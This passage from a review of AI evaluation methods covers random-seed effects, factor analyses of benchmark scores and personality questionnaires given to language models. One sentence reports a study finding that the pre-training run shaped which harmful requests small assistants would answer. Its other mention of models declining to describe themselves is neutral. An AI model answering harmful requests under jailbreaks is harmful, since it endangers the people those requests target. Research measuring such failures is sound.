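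Jordan also estimated that with unlimited test images, the standard deviation of the networks' accuracy would be about 0.033 percentage points, compared with 0.149 on the actual test. The test's reliability as a measure of differences between seeds is therefore 0.033² / 0.149², or about 0.05. After only four training passes, the two standard deviations were 0.52 and 0.56, which gives a reliability of 0.86. Networks with some seeds learn faster than others, but the rest catch up with enough training.

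The networks answer consistently despite a reliability of 0.05. A trained classifier normally gives the same answer every time it gets the same image, so repeating the test would produce nearly perfect agreement. Each network has a stable pattern of right and wrong answers that distinguishes it from the others. But its pattern on one set of images barely predicts its score on another.

The networks' errors on different images were also nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of images, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points. The networks therefore resemble the imaginary programs of the previous section, which had no profile and got each item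 right by chance, at a rate set by its difficulty. The difference is that each network's chance results were fixed once, during training. Correlations too weak to see in single pairs could still add up, so a network might have a slight tendency to do well on cats and badly on dogs.

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies the same formula to language models, but splits repeated trials on the same questions instead of splitting the questions. It measured how much irrelevant text in the prompt changed a model's success on each question. On one benchmark, the corrected reliability was at least 0.75 for all eight models, which shows that each model's pattern over those questions is repeatable. Testing whether a general attribute underlies the pattern requires splitting the questions, as Jordan did with images.

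### Language models trained from ten seeds

For language models, the main resource is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a set of 50 training runs at five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds at each size. All the runs used the same English documents, about 300 billion tokens in total, and the seed determined both the starting weights and how the documents were shuffled and grouped.

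On multiple-choice tests, models of the same size reached similar accuracy whatever the seed. They agreed much less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two sets of science questions, kappa settled at about 0.5. If two models spread their answers evenly over four options, they would agree on 25% of the questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 would mean they agreed on 62.5%. So two models can have nearly the same score and still answer more than a third of the questions differently. Kappa can't show whether this reflects different strengths or the kind of unstructured disagreement that Jordan found in image classifiers.

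Van der Wal and colleagues found that scores on gender bias tests varied a good deal between models trained with different seeds. They suspect that the models' actual biases differ less than their scores do, and that the tests are unreliable because they have too few items or poor ones.

Two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, both at the largest size (seeds 3 and 4). During training, their prediction error suddenly jumped and their accuracy dropped. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found the same two by comparing the probabilities that the finished models assign to text. These two do differ broadly from the other models of that size, but because their training went wrong.

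Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five of the ten seeds through training. For each of 4,662 tokens of text, they compared the probabilities p and q that two models gave to every possible next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(token) × log[p(token) / q(token)]

The divergence is zero if the two models give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. At first the models became more alike, because all of them were learning how common each word is. Then, between about step 256 and step 2,000 of 143,000, they moved sharply apart as they began to use the context, even though every model was getting better at predicting text. After that the larger models slowly converged again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The convergence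 at the largest size is more notable because the sample included one of the two failed runs.

The remaining differences depended on the type of word. Models trained from different seeds gave similar probabilities for common words and for function words such as "the" and "of". They differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Their probabilities for rare words were further apart after training than before it.

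A classifier can detect some of the differences between models trained from different seeds, though a reader would hardly notice them in a single text. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three models, each with a billion weights, from different seeds. They collected up to a million texts from each model and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote a text. It was right 46.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A simpler classifier that only counted words was right 44.5% of the time, so most of the detectable difference was in how often each model used particular words. When the researchers extended training from 100 billion to a trillion tokens, in runs that varied either the data order or the starting weights, the models became harder to tell apart.

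Some trace of the starting weights may survive training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that, after training on about ten billion tokens, a model's biases still correlated with those it had before training, and that using the same data in the same order did not remove the differences between seeds. This is enough to establish a model's origin, but it doesn't show that the trace affects anything a user would care about.

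Researchers who are not interested in the seed can average over it. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *From Parallels to Divergence*, built 96 artificial languages to study action nominal constructions, which express an event as a noun phrase ("John's destruction of the city"). They trained three small models per language, each from a different seed, and tested whether the models gave grammatical sentences higher probability than ungrammatical ones. The models did so in 88.4% of cases, averaged over all languages, item types and seeds. An average like this describes a language and a model design, and treats differences between seeds as noise.

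### The same test score, different grammar

Models trained with different seeds differ most when a test departs from what they saw in training. In the classic case, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, the task that Laverghetta and colleagues later used. All 100 models started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the fine-tuning examples and the starting weights of a small added output layer.

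All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. On average, two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the 9,815 items. All 100 were right on 6,526 items and wrong on another 526.

McCoy and colleagues' second test was designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This shortcut works often enough in ordinary data, but it fails on the items below, where the first sentence does not imply the second. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

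| Type of item | Example | Lowest of 100 models | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. / The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. / The author saw the judge. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
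| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. / The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. / The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Over all five types, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. One model nearly always took the shortcut, while another with the same score on the standard test avoided it more than half the time. Accuracy varied much less in the other main categories of the second test, so the seed mattered where the training data fit more than one rule, rather than making the models unpredictable in general. Even where several rules fit, the seed sometimes made little difference. For example, almost every model got passives wrong.

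This is the best evidence in the seed-only literature for something like a trait. Chance could not easily produce a range from 0% to 66%, and later work found a matching difference in the weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes how Juneja and colleagues sorted the 100 models by whether they lay in the same "basin", a region of possible weights within which the training error stays low. This gave essentially the same two groups as the test scores, one that used sentence structure and one that mostly matched words. But the seed seems to have decided which of two available solutions each model ended up with, which is far less variety than 100 distinct individuals would show.

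McCoy and colleagues point out that children arrive at much the same grammar despite hearing very different sentences as they grow up, whereas the networks learned different grammars from identical examples.

Jordan found that all seeds are about equally good, with two exceptions. The first was an unfamiliar kind of test. When Jordan took 1,000 networks trained on photographs and tested them on sketches, the estimated true spread in accuracy rose from 0.034 to 0.257 percentage points. The second was unstable fine-tuning. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a language task and estimated the true spread at 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger. For the larger version, choosing the best of many seeds does produce a better model.

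Changing the random seed can alter a network's internal arrangement, its answers to individual items and its behaviour on unfamiliar material while barely changing its average score. Benchmark averages are therefore a poor measure of individuality, and a profile that includes unusual items is a better one. Such a profile still needs a split-half check, because differences on individual items may not reflect any underlying attribute.

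### Comparing released models

Two commercial models differ in data, size and post-training, and usually in seed as well, so a researcher who finds that one is more agreeable than the other cannot tell from the scores which difference is responsible. Data, size and post-training probably account for most of it. When Suzuki and colleagues applied their classifier to six public models from different developers, it identified the source of a text 85% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. That margin over chance is far larger than the one they found for models that differed only in seed.

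*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 small assistants and found that the particular pre-training run affected which harmful requests a model answered much more than the choice of training data did.

To credit a difference between models to the training recipe, a researcher needs to know how much the same measure varies between seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) uses three seeds to test the benefit of a preliminary stage of training on artificial data. Without that stage, the average score on a range of tasks was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, so one seed would have been enough to estimate it. But the stage's effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed, so a researcher with a single seed could have reported either that it harms grammar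 or that it helps.

Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial model can check how much its profile depends on the random seed, because that requires training the model again. A published profile of such a model describes one training run, and readers can't tell which parts of it a second run would reproduce.

The experiments are also a weak guide to the size of the effect in current models, which are much larger. The PolyPythias stop at 410 million weights, and Suzuki and colleagues' models had a billion. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of a model with seven billion weights, but its intermediate versions are not public. The trends within these experiments are mixed. Larger models converged more in Fehlauer and colleagues' data, and longer training made Suzuki and colleagues' models harder to distinguish, which suggests that seeds might matter less in today's models. But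 in Jordan's fine-tuning experiment, the larger version of BERT was less stable. Post-training also adds randomness. When Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned one pre-trained model three times, changing only the order of the examples, their classifier could again distinguish the results, with 40.3% accuracy against 33.3% by chance.

These experiments tested only image recognition, science questions, grammar, word choice and refusals. None included a personality inventory, so they give no direct estimate of how much a model's extraversion or anxiety score would change if its developer retrained it with a different seed.

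## Correlations between benchmark scores across many models

Outsiders can look up a commercial model's benchmark scores, even though they cannot retrain it with a new seed. Scores from many models form a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, like a psychologist's table of people and tests. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) used a table of 60 models and 44 benchmarks to investigate whether the scores depend on many separate abilities or a few shared ones.

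In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a single "general intelligence", or g. If models show the same pattern, a profile of 44 scores may measure little beyond a model's overall ability. Anything that makes the model different in kind would then have to appear in the part of its scores that overall ability doesn't explain.

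### Components and factors

Principal component analysis looks for the single number per model that best summarises its row of the table:

1. Put all the benchmarks on one scale, by subtracting each column's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Call the results z₁, z₂ and so on up to z_K, where K is the number of benchmarks.
2. Give each benchmark a weight and add up the weighted scores: G = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_Kz_K. The squares of the weights must add up to 1.
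3. Choose the weights that make G vary as much as possible from model to model.

G is the first component, and the share of variance it explains is its own variance divided by K. Repeating the procedure, but requiring the new scores to be uncorrelated with G, gives the second component, and so on.

If every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, all the weights are equal and the first component's share is

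share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If four benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.5, the first principal component explains 62.5% of the variance in scores. If they correlate at 0.9, it explains 92.5%. Even if the scores were unrelated, it would explain 25% in a very large sample of models. Saying that one component explains 92% of the variance is therefore largely another way of saying that the benchmarks correlate at about 0.9.

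Factor analysis goes further and proposes where the scores come from:

z = λ × g + u

Here g is the model's position on the general factor, λ is the benchmark's loading (how strongly it depends on that factor), and u is the part of the score that the benchmark does not share with the others. If the benchmarks share only the general factor, the correlation between any two should equal the product of their loadings. For example, benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. If both are coding tests and they correlate at 0.95 instead, the analyst needs another factor and would probably name it "coding" after the benchmarks that load on it.

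A general factor describes differences between models, so it can miss important abilities. The ADeLe Team (2026), which promotes an alternative method, points out that an ability cannot appear as a factor if nearly all models of a generation have it or nearly all lack it. For example, if every model in the table writes grammatical English, grammar explains none of the variance in their scores.

A general factor also doesn't have to reflect a single cause. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes g as a statistical summary, which is well established in people, from g as something in the head that produces the scores, which psychologists still dispute. Godfrey Thomson offered the classic alternative explanation in 1916. If there are 100 unrelated, equally important skills and each test draws on 70 of them at random, any two tests will share about 49 skills, so their scores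 will correlate at about 49/70, or 0.7. These tests would yield a strong general factor even though nobody has a general ability.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that a model can do well on many tasks because its developers trained it for many tasks. Similarly, an engineer can train a robot to play handball, badminton and polo well without supposing that it needs an underlying "athletic intelligence".

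### From three factors to one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first factor analyses of language models, using 29 models and 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They settled on three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next token) and reasoning. Together these explained 82% of the variance.

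The sample of 29 language models was small for so many tasks, and the three-factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on a common index of fit where researchers usually want at least 0.95. A second method, less sensitive to sample size, grouped the tasks in much the same way. But the language models were closely related, since 21 of the 29 came from three companies and many were different sizes or versions of one product.

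Some of the factors, which supposedly represent abilities, may partly reflect how developers trained the models. Models post-trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50).

A benchmark's name is also an unreliable guide to what it measures. BBQ, a test of whether models rely on social stereotypes, had one of the highest loadings on Burnell and colleagues' reasoning factor. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), a method for checking benchmarks item by item, offers an explanation. To answer one BBQ question, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, a model has to keep track of who is who and reason from the evidence given.

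In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac used scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and benchmark results. Their main analysis covered 591 models. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities that psychologists distinguish in people: reasoning about new problems, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematical knowledge.

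All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with an average that is usually between 0.45 and 0.50 in people. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in the models' scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people. A set of questions on algebra, statistics and econometrics had the highest loading on this factor, at 0.96.

The analysis did not support the four planned abilities. The model that included them gave impossible results (negative variances), and simpler models with one or two factors fit badly. Ilić and Gignac then tried a general factor for all 12 tests plus a smaller factor for the knowledge and reading tests. They also allowed three pairs of tests to correlate for reasons outside the factors, and added one of those pairs after looking at the fit. This model fit acceptably on most measures. This is good evidence for a strong general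 factor, but the smaller factor needs testing on new data.

Part of the general factor's strength may come from the choice of tests. Most of the 12 tests consisted of multiple-choice questions from one collection, MMLU, and scores on the European and American history tests correlated at 0.97. None of the 12 tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that the similarity of the tests may have inflated the factor, though they note that in people, verbal tests correlate with one another at only 0.55 to 0.60. Long tests also raise correlations by reducing random error, but the six shortest tests still had an average correlation of 0.63.

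The models were more varied than most human samples. On the American history test, where guessing gives 25%, the average score was 65%, with a standard deviation of 31 points. A sample that includes both models near chance and models that answer most questions correctly will show high correlations between scores on almost any set of school subjects, as would a sample of six-year-olds and university students.

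The results from 2023 and 2024 conflict less than their different numbers of factors suggest. Burnell and colleagues' three factors were positively correlated with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51, so one could place a general factor above them. Their battery also included several direct tests of next-token prediction, which Ilić and Gignac's lacked. The ADeLe Team attributes such disagreements to changing populations of models and to benchmarks that cover too little of what models can do.

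Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model learned from training on similar material.

### Models are not independent draws

Factor analysts usually assume that each row of the table is a separate draw from a population. Language models violate this assumption, because developers build each generation to improve on the last. An invented example with two benchmarks and two models a year shows what can happen:

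| Model | Year | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 40 | 44 |
| B | 2023 | 44 | 40 |
| C | 2024 | 60 | 64 |
| D | 2024 | 64 | 60 |
| E | 2025 | 80 | 84 |
| F | 2025 | 84 | 80 |

Across all six models, the correlation between coding and mathematics scores is about 0.97, and the first component explains more than 98% of the variance. The high correlation comes entirely from progress between years. Within each year, the model that is better at coding is worse at mathematics, so the correlation is −1. (With only two models a year, it has to be either 1 or −1, but it is −1 every time.) The overall correlation therefore doesn't show that coding and mathematics depend on the same ability, and it would mislead anyone choosing between E and F.

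Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks in its database. Benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlate almost as highly (0.68) as those in the same category (0.79). But Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations. One such benchmark includes models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

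Common ancestry causes a similar problem. Suppose a table contains 300 slightly altered copies of one model and 300 of another, and the second model is better at everything. All the benchmarks will correlate at nearly 1, and the large sample will make the result look very secure, although the table contains only two distinct models. Krakauer notes that developers train even models with no common ancestor on overlapping collections of internet text and work to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks.

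### Removing near-copies

Ilić and Gignac anticipated the ancestry objection. They began with 3,862 models, many of them slight variations on one another, and reduced the sample in three ways:

- A clustering program grouped near-identical models. After the researchers had also dropped models that later disappeared from the website and one duplicate entry, 2,415 remained.
- Starting from those 2,415, the researchers judged from names and sizes which models were distinct, and kept 1,599.
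- Again starting from the 2,415, they treated two models as too similar if they had the same number of weights and if 20 or fewer single-character edits would turn one name into the other. This left 591.

The factor results were much the same in all three samples, so the general factor does not depend on a particular rule for removing copies. But the number of "individuals" on the same website was 591, 1,599 or 2,415, depending on the rule. Ilić and Gignac say that no universally accepted criterion for uniqueness exists, and they describe it as a continuum from new designs trained from scratch down to clones. Unlike a psychologist testing people, a researcher testing models therefore has to decide first which of them count as different individuals.

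The strictest rule also identified shared ancestry only roughly. Any two names of up to 20 characters are within 20 edits of each other, so the rule could discard one of two unrelated models of equal size. It could also keep several versions of the same original model if they had long, different names. None of the three rules accounts for progress over time.

### Comparing models from the same period

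Krakauer addressed the problem of time with a much smaller table of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen had scores on all five main benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first component explained 90% of the variance.

To remove the effect of progress, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. Release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. After this adjustment, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All the correlations remained positive, unlike in the invented example, where removing the trend reverses the correlation.

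Much of the remaining factor may be due to model size. Companies often release large and small models together, and a large model usually beats a small one from the same month on every test. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's number of weights and its score on their general factor.

Krakauer also analysed each period separately, using the four benchmarks other than GPQA Diamond:

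| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| Late September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets these figures as the rise and fall of a general factor. While all companies were building larger models by the same recipe, the models differed mainly in how far that scaling had gone. Then companies began to specialise, and some trained models to reason at length before answering, so a model's score on one benchmark predicted its score on another less well.

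Samples this small are weak evidence of change. For one pair of benchmarks, a correlation of 0.90 among eight models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.53 to 0.98. For a correlation of 0.73 among seven models, the interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.96. The averages in the table combine six pairs and are somewhat more stable, but not enough to establish a fall from 92% to 80%.

The evidence from the last period, which has only four models, is weaker still. Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from mid-2024 to remove any real correlation, and the first component still explained 64% or more in one of every twenty shuffles. With four models, chance would produce a figure that high much more often. The 64% in the last period is therefore compatible with a general factor, two factors, or no relation between the benchmarks. Krakauer states that the test cannot be applied to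 four models and that the two-factor reading of that period is only descriptive.

The correlations may also have declined partly because the benchmarks became too easy. When scores are near the maximum, random error makes up more of the differences between models, which lowers correlations. Average performance on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the second and third periods.

The evidence is stronger for a general factor within a single period. For the eight models from 2023 and early 2024, and again for the seven from mid-2024, the first component was far larger than in the shuffled data. No second component passed the same test in any of Krakauer's analyses.

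### What is left after general capability

Removing the general component leaves variation that could show how models differ in kind. Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks became negative after this removal, and interpreted this as a trade-off in which models that are better at one kind of task are worse at another.

The arithmetic would produce negative correlations in any case. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero once that component is removed. If some remainders are positive, others must be negative. The average correlation between them must therefore be close to −1/(K − 1), where K is the number of benchmarks. For five benchmarks this is −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

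The correlations between individual pairs of benchmarks are more informative than the average. Competition mathematics and graduate science stayed positively correlated (0.59), as did school mathematics and programming (0.53), while school mathematics and graduate science had a strong negative correlation (−0.80). This pattern may reflect a real difference between hard reasoning and routine execution. But the correlation between competition mathematics and graduate science fell from 0.92 in one period to 0.13 in the next, with seven models in each, so the grouping is not yet reliable.

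Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) analyzed a broader set of benchmarks, all created in 2023 or later. The first component explained about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it tended to do well at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work over many steps, and poorly on visual tests and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

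Epoch AI uses this result to weigh two explanations of the general component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look similar in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

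The evidence is weak for statistical reasons too. Many models had no score on many benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on the five most similar models. This could exaggerate patterns shared by a family of models.

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, studied more recent models but used only two benchmarks. Across 34 models that ten companies and laboratories released between 2024 and 2026, scores on SWE-bench, which consists of real software problems, correlated at 0.72 with scores on GPQA Diamond. Amin used each release's distance from the overall trend to infer what its developer emphasised. The slope relating the two benchmarks differed up to fivefold between laboratories, but each laboratory had only three or four models on average, so the individual slopes must be very uncertain.

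Both analyses find differences between developers more than between individual models. The five most "Claude-y" models came from several separate training runs over about a year, so whatever the second component measures seems to persist from one of a developer's models to the next. If a benchmark profile mainly reflects general capability and the developer, it contains little that is specific to one model.

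### Scales based on what tasks demand

Removing copies and separating periods makes a sample of models cleaner, but the factors still depend on which models are in it. Item response theory has the same limitation when it estimates item difficulty from a group of respondents. For example, Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks to put models on a common scale. The ADeLe Team objects that such scales shift whenever the models and benchmarks change.

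Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, avoid this by rating the tasks instead of comparing the models. They wrote 18 rubrics, each rating how much a task requires of one thing, such as quantitative reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, or working out what other people believe, on a scale from 0 to 5 and above. They used GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

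To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers take the items that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand, fit a falling S-shaped curve, and estimate the level at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate does not depend on other models' results.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of the work, illustrate the difference between such an ability and an ordinary score. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant items correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest items would lower its score to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3, because its success rate at each level of difficulty would not change.

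The method can also explain results that look inconsistent. One small reasoning model scored 90.5% on GSM8K but 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, although both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. Its estimated ability in quantitative reasoning was 4.5. A typical GSM8K item requires level 2, while the hard OlymMATH items often require level 4 or 5 in some kinds of reasoning. Among the 15 models in the study, knowledge depended mostly on size. Models trained to reason before answering did better on logic, mathematics and understanding other minds, even when they were small.

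Differences like these would be hard to see in a single general score. They are consistent with the general factor, because a large reasoning model can lead on most scales and still have an uneven profile.

A profile of traits should also predict performance on new tasks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained a separate program for each model to predict from an item's demand ratings whether the model would answer it correctly. They measured how often the program gave a higher probability of success to an item the model passed than to one it failed. Guessing would give 50%. The average was about 84% for new items from tasks the program was trained on, 81% for new tasks and 75% for new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did about as well on familiar tasks but lost more accuracy on new benchmarks.

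These predictions are stronger evidence than a correlation between benchmarks because they were tested on tasks that weren't used to build the predictor. But they use the ratings of the items and the model's past results, not its 18 ability scores. They show that the ratings capture much of what makes an item hard for a given model, but they don't establish that the model has 18 separate abilities corresponding to the names of the rubrics.

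The scales are also less reliable for strong models. Few items were above level 5, so ability estimates beyond that level are extrapolations. To fit the curves, the researchers assumed that success would fall to zero at level 20 and gave this assumption half of the total weight. The newest models they tested were OpenAI's o1 and others of about the same age, and they acknowledge that the scales need harder items as AI improves. Until someone adds them, a leading model's ability profile will depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve where data are scarce.

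## Personality questionnaires given to models

Unlike most benchmark questions, a personality item such as "I am the life of the party" has no answer key when the respondent is a language model. The score therefore depends more on how the researcher asks, and researchers can't use correct answers to judge which way of asking is better.

### How a model takes a questionnaire

Shao and colleagues printed their instructions in full. Each prompt contains the questionnaire's name, one statement with numbered answer options, and a question about how accurately the statement describes the model. The model has to answer from its "usual stable tendencies" and must not play a human. It may answer only with an option number or, for statements with no stable counterpart in an AI, "N/A".

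The researcher then scores the answers using the published key. On a five-point scale, the researcher subtracts the answer to each reverse-keyed item from 6, then averages the scores for each trait. A model that answers 4 to "I am the life of the party" and 2 to the reverse-keyed "I don't talk a lot" gets (4 + 4) / 2 = 4 for extraversion.

Studies differ in how much of the questionnaire the model can see. Shao and colleagues sent every item as a separate request, so no answer could influence another. Fedorinina and colleagues put the whole questionnaire into one prompt. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, mostly asked one question at a time in a continuing conversation, so the model's earlier answers became part of its input. A model that has just rated itself as talkative may rate itself as outgoing to match.

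Studies differ in how they repeat the questionnaires. Shao and colleagues ran each questionnaire five times at the provider's default temperature, and Fedorinina and colleagues ran it three times at each of four temperature settings. Tosato and colleagues mostly kept the temperature at 0 and varied the order of the questions instead.

Many models decline to describe themselves, and every way of handling this can affect the scores. Fedorinina and colleagues tried several prompts and kept the one that produced the fewest refusals and the most usable answers. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPsychoBench*, avoided refusals by asking the model to play a light role, which risks measuring the role instead of the model. Tosato and colleagues discarded a whole run if it contained one unusable answer. Under that rule, a model that gives unusable answers 1% of the time would lose more than a third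 of its runs on a 44-item questionnaire.

When a model gave no usable answer, Shao and colleagues asked again, up to five times per item, and kept the first usable one. A model that declines an item half the time will decline it five times in a row only about 3% of the time. One that declines it 80% of the time will still get a score about two-thirds of the time. The count of missing answers therefore understates how often a model declined, and some scores come from items that the model had already called inapplicable.

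### Profiles from training text

Pellert and colleagues expect each model to have its own profile of traits absorbed from its training text. In *AI Psychometrics*, they argue that standard inventories can find this profile more systematically than the improvised questions researchers had often used. They tested small BERT-style models trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. For each questionnaire item, they computed how strongly the model rated the item as implying each answer option, so answers were not randomly sampled and the model could not refuse.

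Pellert and colleagues gave language models questionnaires, including one on the Big Five, the most widely used set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The six English models had similar profiles, agreeable and extraverted with little neuroticism. On a questionnaire about moral concerns, the models put more weight on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans do. Pellert and colleagues warn against taking the comparison with people too far, because a model's traits come from language alone, without a body or physical surroundings.

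Recent chat assistants answer the moral questionnaire differently from earlier models. The nine that Shao and colleagues tested in 2026 generally rated fairness and avoiding harm above purity, authority and loyalty. The two studies used different methods, so their results can be compared only loosely, but post-training is a likely cause of the change. If so, a current model's profile may depend as much on its developer as on the people who wrote its training text.

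### One model as 1,250 respondents

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) tests the use of personality questionnaires on language models by the standards psychologists apply to a new questionnaire. The work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. It covers 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families, including six base models and twelve post-trained to follow instructions.

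The usual statistics for reliability and validity require a population of respondents who differ. Serapio-García and colleagues created one for each model by varying the prompt. They combined 50 short biographies ("I like to remodel homes"), five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer scale to make 1,250 simulated respondents. Each respondent answered a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, a 44-item one and 11 tests of related attributes. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the allowed answers instead of letting it write freely. A model that would nearly always reply that it is only an AI can still get a score this way, because the method uses whatever small probability it gives to the allowed answers.

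For reliability, they relied mainly on Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether the items of a scale rise and fall together. If the items have equal variances, it is

α = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

where K is the number of items and r is their average correlation. The long questionnaire has 60 items per trait, so even an average correlation of 0.1 gives an alpha of 0.87. PaLM with 62 billion weights scored between −0.55 and 0.67 as a base model. A negative alpha means that items for the same trait tended to move in opposite directions. After post-training, the average was in the mid to high 0.90s.

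Validity took three further checks:

- A trait's scores on the two Big Five questionnaires should correlate strongly.
- That correlation should exceed the correlations with other traits, on average by at least 0.40.
- The traits should relate to other attributes as they do in people. For example, agreeable respondents should report less aggression, and open ones more creativity.

Post-training made the largest difference. The table gives the average correlation between the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait.

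| Model | Base model | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.01 | 0.59 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o and the largest post-trained PaLM had the best results, at 0.90. Five of the 18 models reached the 0.40 margin in the second check.

These figures are some evidence against the idea that traits come directly from the training text, since the base models were trained on that text too. But a base model may fail to take the test. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli, 2023) found that base models often continued a questionnaire with more questions instead of answering it.

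Gupta and colleagues also object to the simulated population. They compare it to having one person take the test as many different people and then declaring the test valid. An actor who understood the characters well would produce excellent statistics, but these would not measure the actor's own personality. The objection is right about what the statistics measure, because all 1,250 respondents share one set of weights. A high alpha therefore shows that the model plays characters coherently, much as Gemini could play schoolchildren with different skills at fractions. Serapio-García and colleagues partly allow for this by calling the personality "synthetic" and asking how well models emulate human traits.

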